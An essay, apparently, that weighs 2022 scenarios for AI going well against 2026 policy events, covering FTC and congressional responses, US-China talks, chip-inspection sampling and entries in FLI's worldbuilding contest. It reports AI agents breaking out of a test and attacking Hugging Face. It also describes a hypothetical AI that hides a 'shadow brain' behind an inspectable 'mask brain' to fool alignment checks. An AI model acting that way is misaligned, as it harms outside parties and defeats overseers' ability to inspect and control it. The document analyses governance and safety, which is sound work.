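The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, opened an investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September. Two weeks later it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. In the same period, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

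None of this required new legislation. National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* says the FTC can use an old ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It could ask whether a company failed to contain an agent that could foreseeably do harm, or whether it exaggerated its safeguards. A large judgment might change how the whole industry tests and insures its systems. But such cases deal with what a company has already done, whereas the framework in Scenario 3 vets a system before anyone uses it.

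Republican Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions about the Hugging Face incident. He said it was reckless of OpenAI to continue testing after it detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). At a hearing on 30 September, he proposed making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes this position as at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

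President Trump preferred an agreement with the companies. On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the voluntary accord with him at the White House. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. He called the accord "morally binding". On 4 October he created a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology.

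The clearest case of an incident leading to a rule came that month. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October, and the next day the task force said that AI companies had an obligation to disclose and remedy security incidents. Its statement included no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The rule's status was also unclear, because more than a week later MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) still described the task force as considering mandatory reporting. Like the convention after Chernobyl, the rule requires information but does not limit the pace of development.

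Trump has repeatedly refused to slow that pace. In September he dismissed calls for guardrails and said that all the country needed was a smart president. On 19 November he told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow anything that would "control and stifle" AI. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he opposed any "robust" regulation, while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) gives the word as "globalist". The second version would allow American laws, but both rule out the worldwide framework of Scenario 3.

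His main reason is competition with China, which puts the United States in something like the position of France in the 1970s. In mid-September, Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that important safety legislation was unlikely before major incidents. If so, the attack on Hugging Face did not count as a major incident, and the accident in Scenario 3 had not yet happened.

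### Which came first, the laws or the accidents

Several important AI laws were older than the incidents.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The European Union's AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | California legislators introduce SB 813 and AB 1405, two bills on outside assessment of AI |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, on transparency about frontier AI |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
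| 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 23 July 2026 | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models begin |
| 9 October 2026 | The White House task force tells companies to report incidents |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect |

The European powers took effect three weeks after the attack, but legislators had set that date two years earlier. The governor of New York signed the state's law seven months before the attack, although it takes effect after the incidents. The incidents cannot explain why legislators proposed these measures, but they may influence how strictly officials apply the laws and may have won votes for bills already under discussion.

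This supports the commenter's view that concern would rise without a major accident. Other events also moved Congress in 2026. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that senators of both parties were working on a safety bill largely because a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic. In a test by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, staff got four popular chatbots to produce information useful for terrorist attacks within 12 hours. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the test, then planned hearings, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026).

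It is hard to say how much the accidents added, because the resignation came only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and everyone involved had heard of the attack. Their effect on the elections of 3 November, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress, is also hard to isolate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and that voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. But many people dislike data centres because they use a lot of energy and water. As with American nuclear power, costs unrelated to accidents may slow the industry down.

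### What a new law would cover

The AI Kill Switch Act is the bill most closely tied to the July attack, since its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, and defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year.

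The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers only systems offered to others. OpenAI's agents began their attack inside a test and used an unreleased model. The testing exemption is sensible because developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, but once agents break out of a test, outsiders need as much protection as they would from a commercial product. The commenter predicted something close to this in 2022, a rule about deployment in response to an accident in development.

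Two other proposals go further and would cover part of development. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the oversight of advanced AI, to add disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks before each new training run and before they use a model internally, and he wants a regulator that can ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. Senator Bernie Sanders goes furthest, with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

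Public opinion favours some action. In a September poll, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* explains why passing a strong law is harder. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. In the new Congress the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. If all of them voted together, they would need four Republican senators to pass a bill, or eleven Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

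80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that has long worried about AI risk, thinks an override would be hard at the current level of concern, or would require Congress to weaken the rules until they were of little use. It is more hopeful about measures with broad support in both parties, such as whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reporting and possibly kill switches. A much worse accident might win over the remaining Republicans, or Trump himself. The resulting law would still bind only companies under American jurisdiction, and if the accident were Chinese, Congress might conclude that American companies should go faster.

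## The scenarios led by governments: US-China cooperation and an Apollo project

Competition with China is President Trump's main reason for refusing to slow AI down. "What success looks like" describes two ways of dealing with such a rival. In Scenario 5, the United States and China agree to both hold back. In Scenario 6, one state gets so far ahead that the others accept its terms.

### An agreement to hold back

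In Scenario 5, governments become alarmed during the 2020s as AI failures kill people, autonomous weapons advance in frightening ways, and engineers use AI for complex problems whose goals are hard to specify. Computer scientists in the West and in China come to agree that alignment is a real problem. A few great powers then decide to prevent any rushed or secret development of potentially transformative AI, even at significant cost. They strongly restrict advanced systems and create an inspectorate similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Researchers from different countries work together on alignment, and the restrictions last until these joint projects have built advanced systems that are robustly aligned with human values.

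The IAEA works largely by accounting. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration against records and measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They can do this because a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make and possible to measure. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors know how much they must not lose track of.

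The comparison makes Scenario 5 look more feasible than it is, because the IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, and does not oblige them to accept inspections, although each has volunteered some civilian sites. In Scenario 5, the United States and China would both have to open some of their most valuable facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1987, when a treaty on medium-range missiles let each side inspect the other's bases. China has never accepted foreign inspection of its nuclear weapons, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more encouraging precedent, since its inspectors visit industrial plants in both the United States and China.

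### Counting chips

An AI inspectorate would have to find the hardware and work out what it was being used for. Finding it is the easier part, because inspectors could record advanced chips at the few factories that make them and track each one to its buyer, and the largest data centres are visible in satellite images. But the chips alone don't reveal their use, since the same ones can train a forbidden system, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather.

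In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell. Software built into each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the network it was training, and developers would keep records of every large training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the fingerprints matched the records. If a share s of the chips had worked on a forbidden system and inspectors examined n chips, their chance of finding at least one of the guilty ones would be

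1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If the secret project used 5% of the chips, inspectors who sampled 60 chips would detect it 95% of the time. If it used 1%, they would need to sample about 300 for the same chance of detection. These numbers hardly depend on the total number of chips, so a huge data centre needs about the same sample size as a modest one.

Sampling only covers the chips that inspectors know about. A country could use chips made before the register began, smuggled chips, or chips from an undeclared factory. It would also need fewer chips each year as training methods improved. If better methods cut the necessary computing by two thirds a year, which is close to some estimates for language models, a system that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need about 400 after five years, few enough to hide easily. The powers would therefore also have to restrict research on training methods, or the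 joint alignment projects would have to succeed fairly quickly.

### The will to stop a defector

Hobbhahn and colleagues do not think that agreements alone would hold. Unless the great powers pay for reliable ways to prevent defection, they expect countries with an interest in TAI to build it anyway. A simple model shows why. A government gains from cheating, on average, when

(1 − d) × G > d × P

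where d is the chance that others detect its programme and stop it, G is what it would gain by finishing, and P is the penalty if they stop it. If d is 90%, a penalty slightly larger than a ninth of the gain is enough to deter. But if the other powers detect the programme and only protest, d is zero, however good the inspectors are.

Shared alarm lowers G because a government that expects to lose control of its own system has little to gain from finishing first. A government that was certain of this would need no inspectors. The treaty is most useful for governments that are worried but unsure, which are also the most likely to suspect that a rival is less worried.

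North Korea shows that inspectors can detect a violation that other governments then fail to stop. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that the country's declaration of its plutonium did not match their samples. Despite years of threats, negotiations and offers of aid, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. North Korea was also poor and isolated, whereas the defector in Scenario 5 could be the United States or China, neither of which would be easy to punish.

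### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China used the meeting to object to American restrictions on its AI sector, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*. A new series of talks began in New York on 20 September 2026, when Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met to discuss trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the AI dialogue took place under the two countries' mechanism for trade consultations. This arrangement gives the AI dialogue regular meetings and senior officials, but a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it.

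Days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. They match closely, but the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and expected the next exchange "by November", while China expected it in November.

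Neither measure restricts anyone's AI, but the channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might break into Chinese infrastructure, and Beijing could mistake this for an American attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo explains that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. The American government has started on the first step, though it is unclear how much force its reporting rule has.

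In October, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, proposed a more ambitious agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The commentary suggested that the next round define a serious loss of control, decide how quickly a country must report one, and set consequences for failing to report. Such an agreement would not restrict development, but it would include a first element of enforcement.

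Bessent instead expected the two sides to use the round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), similarly wanted the governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such talks could lead to the common standards of Scenario 5, although Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

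The two governments set the round for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi had discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the main result the next day, which was that both presidents had agreed that AI should never start a major military operation without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

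This resembles the narrow ban on AI in weapons decisions that Hobbhahn and colleagues hoped would set a precedent, but so far the precedent is weak. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account says only that the two countries should prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Nobody has said whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding extends that principle to more kinds of weapon.

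Contacts of this kind can lead to inspections, but slowly. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the treaty that let inspectors into missile bases followed 24 years later.

### Alarm without restraint

Scenario 5 assumes that governments alarmed about AI will want to restrict it. Some of that alarm already exists. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Several prominent Chinese experts also take the dangers seriously. Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that AI has already begun to help improve itself.

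But at a forum in Hong Kong that Xue moderated in early December, Chinese advisers rejected calls by Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a more cautious pace. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, put development above everything else. Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy, recommended following the model of civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. He also thought scientific evidence and market conditions should set the pace, not appeals from powerful people with their own interests.

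Gong's suspicion is understandable. A general pause would preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began, so a proposal from the leading American companies looks self-serving from Beijing even if it is sincere. But the disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Gao would accept limits on systems that can exceed their design or change their own goals, which are the systems Scenario 5 is mainly about.

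China also wants a different kind of agreement from the one in the scenario, where a few great powers make the rules. Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi has also encouraged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing nations build up their abilities. Sharing AI this way would spread the benefits more widely, but it is hard to combine with strict inspection, because anyone can download an open model and develop it further, possibly on too few chips for inspectors to notice.

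### A government with a commanding lead

In Scenario 6, TAI requires more computing power than private companies can afford. States therefore take over the largest programmes and acquire much of the world's hardware, talent and data. The biggest government project gets far enough ahead to spend heavily on alignment and other safety work. Other countries then agree to stop developing their own TAI and compromise on political goals in exchange for access to the leader's technology. If a few refuse, the leader and its partners have enough economic power to make refusal extremely costly.

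The size of a project's lead limits how long it can pause or slow down to work on safety. Suppose a project is twelve months ahead of its nearest rival, and both advance at the same speed. It can stop for twelve months, or work at half speed for two years, before the rival catches up. If the rival steals the model after six months, the rest of the lead is lost. The leader also has to estimate its lead from imperfect intelligence about a secret foreign programme, and a government that overestimates its rival will use too little of its lead for safety work.

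The Apollo project scenario is named after the American programme that landed people on the moon. The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, puts the cost of Apollo from 1960 to 1973 at $257 billion in 2020 dollars, which is a little over $300 billion at 2026 prices. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026 alone after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans.

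| | Apollo, 1960–1973 | The four companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total at 2026 prices | a little over $300 billion | about $725 billion, later raised |
| Average per year | about $23 billion | about $725 billion |
| Share of the American economy in the most expensive year | under 0.4% | a little over 2% |

The companies also spend this money on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and they compete with one another instead of running a single project. But even half of it is more than Apollo's total cost, so private companies can still fund computing on this scale.

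The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, and their plans for 2026 were about 77% higher. Two more years of such growth would bring the total to nearly $2.3 trillion a year, about twice the American defence budget, and investors might still refuse to pay. The government would struggle to pay that much too. It is more likely to take over a project for another reason, such as to keep the model from foreign spies or because only it can secure enough electricity. These reasons apply whatever the project costs, so Scenario 6 does not really depend on its premise about cost.

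### Proposals for a government project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI that surpasses the best human minds at every task. It wanted Congress to fund leading AI and data centre companies through long contracts and to give their supplies the highest priority in defence procurement. The programme was meant to win a race, and the recommendation did not propose using any of the lead for safety.

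Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had described something much closer to Scenario 6 in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that June. He expected the American government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. A healthy lead, he thought, would let the country slow down at the critical moment to work on alignment. He argued that once China saw that it would lose, the United States should offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and leave China's internal affairs alone, in exchange for rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

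The federal government has started a more modest project, the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It connects the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data in a shared platform for training AI and speeding up research in fields such as energy and materials. Its private partners keep control of their own models. The mission gives the government more expertise and hardware, but companies were still the leading developers of general AI in late 2026.

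### Whether rivals would accept the terms

The United States once had a lead like the one in Scenario 6 and offered a similar bargain. In 1946, when only Americans had atomic bombs, the Baruch Plan proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere and promote peaceful uses. The authority could inspect any country, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. Despite the clear American lead and a fairly generous offer, the plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and would not surrender its veto. Soviet spies had already obtained much of the bomb's design, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

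Sharing the technology can also help others catch up. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A country with access to a powerful AI could train its own system on the AI's answers, or ask it for help with research. The leader could monitor requests and withhold the model itself, but withholding more would leave it with less to offer.

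*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argues that rivals would resort to sabotage, not just refuse. If one country seemed close to an AI that would give it lasting dominance, the others would fear for their survival, whether that country controlled the AI or lost control of it, and would have strong reasons to stop the project first. They could begin with spying and cyberattacks on training runs and, if necessary, bomb the data centres. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They think an American Manhattan Project would provoke such sabotage, because a huge computing complex in the desert would be impossible to hide.

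This creates a serious problem for Scenario 6. Other states will accept the leader's terms only if they can see its lead, but seeing it also gives them a reason to attack. The argument is less convincing as a description of a stable peace. Everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, but AI improves gradually, so a government might not know when its rival was about to cross the line. An attack might also start a war while delaying the project by only a few months. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could reduce these dangers by making their projects more transparent and allowing inspections. Fear of sabotage could therefore lead states to adopt parts of Scenario 5 without as much shared alarm about alignment.

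### Racing and trusting

The two scenarios get in each other's way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried government values joint restraint at 4, racing against a rival that holds back at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back alone at 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the government does better by holding back when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

which means that p must be more than two thirds. A national project to win the race tells the rival that p is far lower, and the rival then races too, even if both would have preferred restraint. If the government is not very worried, and values racing alone at 5, it races whatever it believes about its rival.

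The size of the American lead also affects the prospects for cooperation, but experts disagree about whether it helps or hurts. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, says that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. But Chan thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. Both could be right, because a leader that feels safe can risk talks even when a follower with a real chance of catching up has little reason to accept limits. In September 1963, with Apollo well under way, President Kennedy proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the moon together, but the joint expedition never happened.

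The conflict is most concrete over chips. An inspectorate would track advanced chips to verify a treaty, whereas the United States controls their export to stay ahead. It imposed its first broad controls on China in October 2022, four months after "What success looks like" appeared, and has since tightened and loosened them several times. In November 2026 the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier model. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is developing its own chips, though he thinks it is many years behind.

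Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures.

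These controls give American officials some practice at tracking chips around the world, and officials have learned from smuggling investigations how hard this is. The controls also give China a reason to build a complete chip industry of its own. If it succeeds, inspectors could no longer count the world's advanced chips at a few factories outside China, and a treaty would depend on China opening its factories to them as well as its data centres.

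## Futures written for a prize: the 2022 worldbuilding contest

In the first half of 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks and benefits of powerful technologies, held a contest that started from a good outcome. It told entrants to assume that the world of 2045 had AGI and was doing well, and asked them to explain how it got there. "What success looks like", from the same year, instead starts from the present and describes how things might go well.

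Worldbuilding means working out the history, politics and technology of an invented world, as novelists and screenwriters do. The institute hoped the contest would get people to think more positively about the future. It also hoped to get ideas for policy and for projects to fund, meet new collaborators, and improve how it talked about risk. Several of its policy initiatives had come from a worldbuilding event in 2019.

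The contest advertised about $100,000 in prizes. First prize was $20,000, the two second prizes were $10,000 each, and the smaller prizes were $1,000 or $2,000. Teams received more than these amounts, and a team of five would get double. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page reports 144 teams, with 352 members from 44 countries. Wagner's *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest* reports about 150 submissions. The judges chose 20 finalists, and the institute announced the winners on 1 July, three days after "What success looks like" appeared.

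### The rules and the objections to them

Every entry had to accept these ground rules:

- The year is 2045, and AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is improving fast, and AI is changing one sector after another.
- The United States, the European Union and China maintain a steady but uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- The world has avoided major wars and other global disasters.
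- Life in 2045 is not dystopian, and people have good reason to be hopeful.

Entrants wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one statistic for each year, and two short stories about a day in 2045. They also made a piece of art, music or video and answered a list of questions. The first question was how their world had kept AGI safe, given that it had existed for years and people were still alive.

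Several readers of the launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that a plausible story could follow all the rules. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, which would transform the world too much for a familiar balance of power to survive. Another found the rules "actively inconsistent" and worried that the stories would spread wrong assumptions. An organiser replied that the aim was a scenario that was interesting but not too interesting, and that the rules changed one thing at a time and were not meant to describe the most likely future. The organiser added that forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave about a 20% chance to a takeoff of more than five years. They therefore considered the premise possible but unlikely, even without the added conditions of peace and prosperity.

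Another reader defended the rules by calculating that a slow takeoff would leave just enough time for a story set five years after AGI. On one common definition of a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles in eight years before it first doubles in two. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9% a year, since 1.09⁸ ≈ 2. If growth reaches 9% halfway through those eight years, and AGI means the AI of that moment, four years of the slow doubling remain. The fast doubling takes two more, so at least six years pass before change becomes too rapid to follow.

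The critic who had said the rules describe a world with "no takeoff at all" replied that even this much growth would cause massive disruption. China's economy grew about that fast for three decades after 1978, which changed the balance of power enormously but did not cause a major war. The rule against wars is therefore easier to defend than the rule that keeps the great powers in balance. Defending the rules also requires a loose definition of AGI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Yelizarova defines it as AI at least as good as a person at every task, and such an AI might well raise growth far above 9%. Aguirre acknowledges a tension between such a powerful technology and such a familiar world, and says resolving it is part of the entrants' job.

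### Better governments first

Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley won one of the second prizes with "Peace Through Prophecy". Wagner (2022) explains in *Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045* that the world's response to covid had convinced him that existing institutions could not handle AI. In his team's story, institutions therefore improve before the crisis comes.

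- 2024: China encourages local governments to automate their administration with AI. A few go further and use AI to set some tax rates or weigh the costs and benefits of policies, sometimes together with prediction markets, where people bet on future events.
- Late 2020s and 2030s: The experiments succeed, and rival regions and countries copy them to grow faster. Each reform makes the next one easier. Governments also start to nationalise AI research and build AI into their armed forces, but they neglect alignment.
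- 2038: In the "Flash Crash War", American and Chinese military AI systems react to each other's ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending ever more aggressive positions. For about a day, each country thinks the other is invading. Talks end the crisis.
- 2040: The great powers sign the Delhi Accords, which merge the leading laboratories into a single Alignment Project and put chip factories and supercomputers under state control.
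- 2045: The public can use AI of nearly human ability, while researchers cautiously test systems slightly beyond it.

The second half resembles the accident and the US-China agreement in "What success looks like". The first half tries to explain why alarmed governments would act sensibly, which those scenarios leave unexplained. By 2038 the United States makes most of its laws through a system called futarchy. Congress chooses a weighted index of goals such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP, and traders bet on whether each proposed law would raise the index. A proposal with a good forecast becomes law automatically if it meets a few basic conditions.

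In the story, prediction markets help governments quickly see that they must solve alignment. Markets are poorly suited to predicting this kind of risk, because a trader who correctly bets on human extinction cannot collect the winnings. A reader of the launch post had raised a similar problem with Metaculus, whose points would be worthless after a singularity. Under Wagner's post, a commenter cited a 2021 article against spending effective altruist resources on promoting futarchy.

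Wagner says that better governance might help a great deal by 2070 but not by 2030. His story ends happily, but nobody in it has yet solved the hardest problem, building an aligned superintelligence. He writes that the odds might be against success even in this cooperative world.

### A machine that reveals its plans

Mako Yass of Auckland won the contest with "To Light". He said on *Imagine a World*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast series about eight of the winning entries, that he entered because other people had called the rules impossible to satisfy. His entry ends with a drug that cures most diseases, people who live indefinitely and colonies around the sun. These outcomes all depend on a test that frightens governments into cooperating.

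Yass described the test in an appendix on the Effective Altruism Forum. Researchers would first work out how an AI stores its knowledge. Its internal symbols might mean nothing to a person, but the researchers could identify them from the relations between them. If two things are the same colour and one is above the other, they might be the sky and the sea, and enough such relations would leave only one possible reading. The researchers would then find how the AI asks itself questions and insert their own. For example, they could ask whether anything like a human would still be walking around in 100 years if the AI had free access to the internet. If the AI expected no survivors, the researchers would take this answer to world leaders. The leaders would stop the arms race and bring every advanced laboratory into one alliance, which would build an aligned AGI.

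Yass feared that the parts of an AI that speak English would also be the parts able to lie, so he wrote some questions in physical terms. One identifies a "probable human" partly by calcium carbonate in the shape of a skeleton. But bone is mostly calcium phosphate, so a system that took the question literally might answer that no humans exist now. Yass also concedes that such questions cannot distinguish a massacre from a future in which people have chosen to change their form.

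A larger problem is that an AI might expect the inspection. It could build what Yass calls a mask brain, a large and readable part that sincerely believes it is friendly, and hide a small shadow brain that keeps the original goal and waits. Keeping the AI ignorant of its makers would not help, he argues, because the simplest explanation for a data centre full of human text is that somebody built it. Yass thought of this problem before the deadline but put it aside to finish the entry, and he does not know how to prevent it. One of his rough ideas is to question the AI in the brief period when it can reason but has not yet guessed that it has makers.

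He therefore does not offer the method as a reliable test of alignment. A reassuring answer would prove little, but a single frightening one might be enough to make governments act. The plan works only if the AI is dangerous but still bad at hiding it, and if leaders believe the result. The events of 2026 give only weak support for the second condition. After AI agents broke out of tests and attacked another company, the White House obtained a voluntary accord rather than a halt, though a machine that predicted human extinction would be more alarming.

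Yass also admits in the appendix that parts of the story are jokes. In the story, a convention agrees after only a week of relaxed discussion on how to combine everyone's wishes into instructions for the AGI. Yass writes that this line made him laugh every time he reread it. He had not wanted to predict endless conflict, in case the prediction helped to cause it. But that week of discussion settles whose values the AI will serve, which is one of the hardest political questions in the subject.

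A reader who signed as Theodore called the choice of winner absurd and wanted a future built on direct democracy, renewable energy and self-sufficient communities. Yass replied that it would have been dishonest to make such reforms a particularly important part of history. Wagner's team had centred its story on political reform, so the first- and second-placed entries differ on what matters most.

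### One system for the whole world

The other second prize went to "Core Central", by seven researchers from two Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In their world, according to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a supercomputer under Antarctica directs a network of smaller AI systems for continents, regions and fields such as health. Friendlier machines called Avatars work with people as teachers, doctors and diplomats.

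In this story, trading blocs in Europe, Africa and South America become closer political unions. Alignment funding increases enormously from the late 2020s, which allows people to build AGI safely around 2040. Governments begin to use the system because it gives good advice, and it tries to be fair to every member country. Other countries see the benefits and join. By the end of the timeline, the world is about to vote on merging into a single state, but the vote has not happened yet, so the entry still keeps the balance of power that the rules require.

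On the institute's podcast, two of the authors, John Burden and Henry Shevlin, argue for a single AGI because two very powerful ones could fight over small differences in their values, even if both wanted to help humanity. They also acknowledge the danger of totalitarianism and hope that people and the AI can keep each other in check.

The main check is a United Nations agency whose officers, some of them Avatars, make sure that Core Central considers the values of many cultures. The agency may improve Core Central's decisions if Core Central is aligned. But an AI founded the agency, so a misaligned Core Central would have had the chance to design its own oversight. The story's safety therefore depends almost entirely on the alignment research of the preceding decade, and the team's summary gives increased funding as the only reason that research succeeded.

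### "Extremely contrived"

Michael Vassar, a former president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expressed the bluntest doubts. He won a third prize with Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith for "Hall of Mirrors", which describes a world where AI systems more limited than AGI have divided society into media bubbles that can't agree on what is real. The only AGI, called Siren, is quarantined so strictly that even people who hear its music are screened and monitored.

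On the institute's podcast, Vassar said it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as fast as it does in his story and still be handled carefully enough to give humanity more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. He thought a good future with AGI required this kind of quarantine unless people could make thousands of years of philosophical progress in 20 years. He considered that laughable, but thought it might be possible within the century with AI and other aids to thinking. His best guess was that humanity would survive because AGI would develop much more slowly than in the story.

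Vassar tried to avoid assumptions with a probability below about 10%. Each assumption may then be plausible on its own, but three independent ones at 10% each have only a 0.1% chance of all being true. He also gave a 70% or 80% chance that the society he described would fall apart well before 2045. The remaining 20% or 30% is far more than a fraction of a percent, so he was presumably referring to the social order, not the AGI inside it.

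The slow progress he hoped for looks less likely now than it did then. In "Hall of Mirrors", Siren is still the only AI that can do important original mathematics in 2045. By August 2026, teams of AI agents were already proposing and testing ways to repair other models.

### What a required happy ending can show

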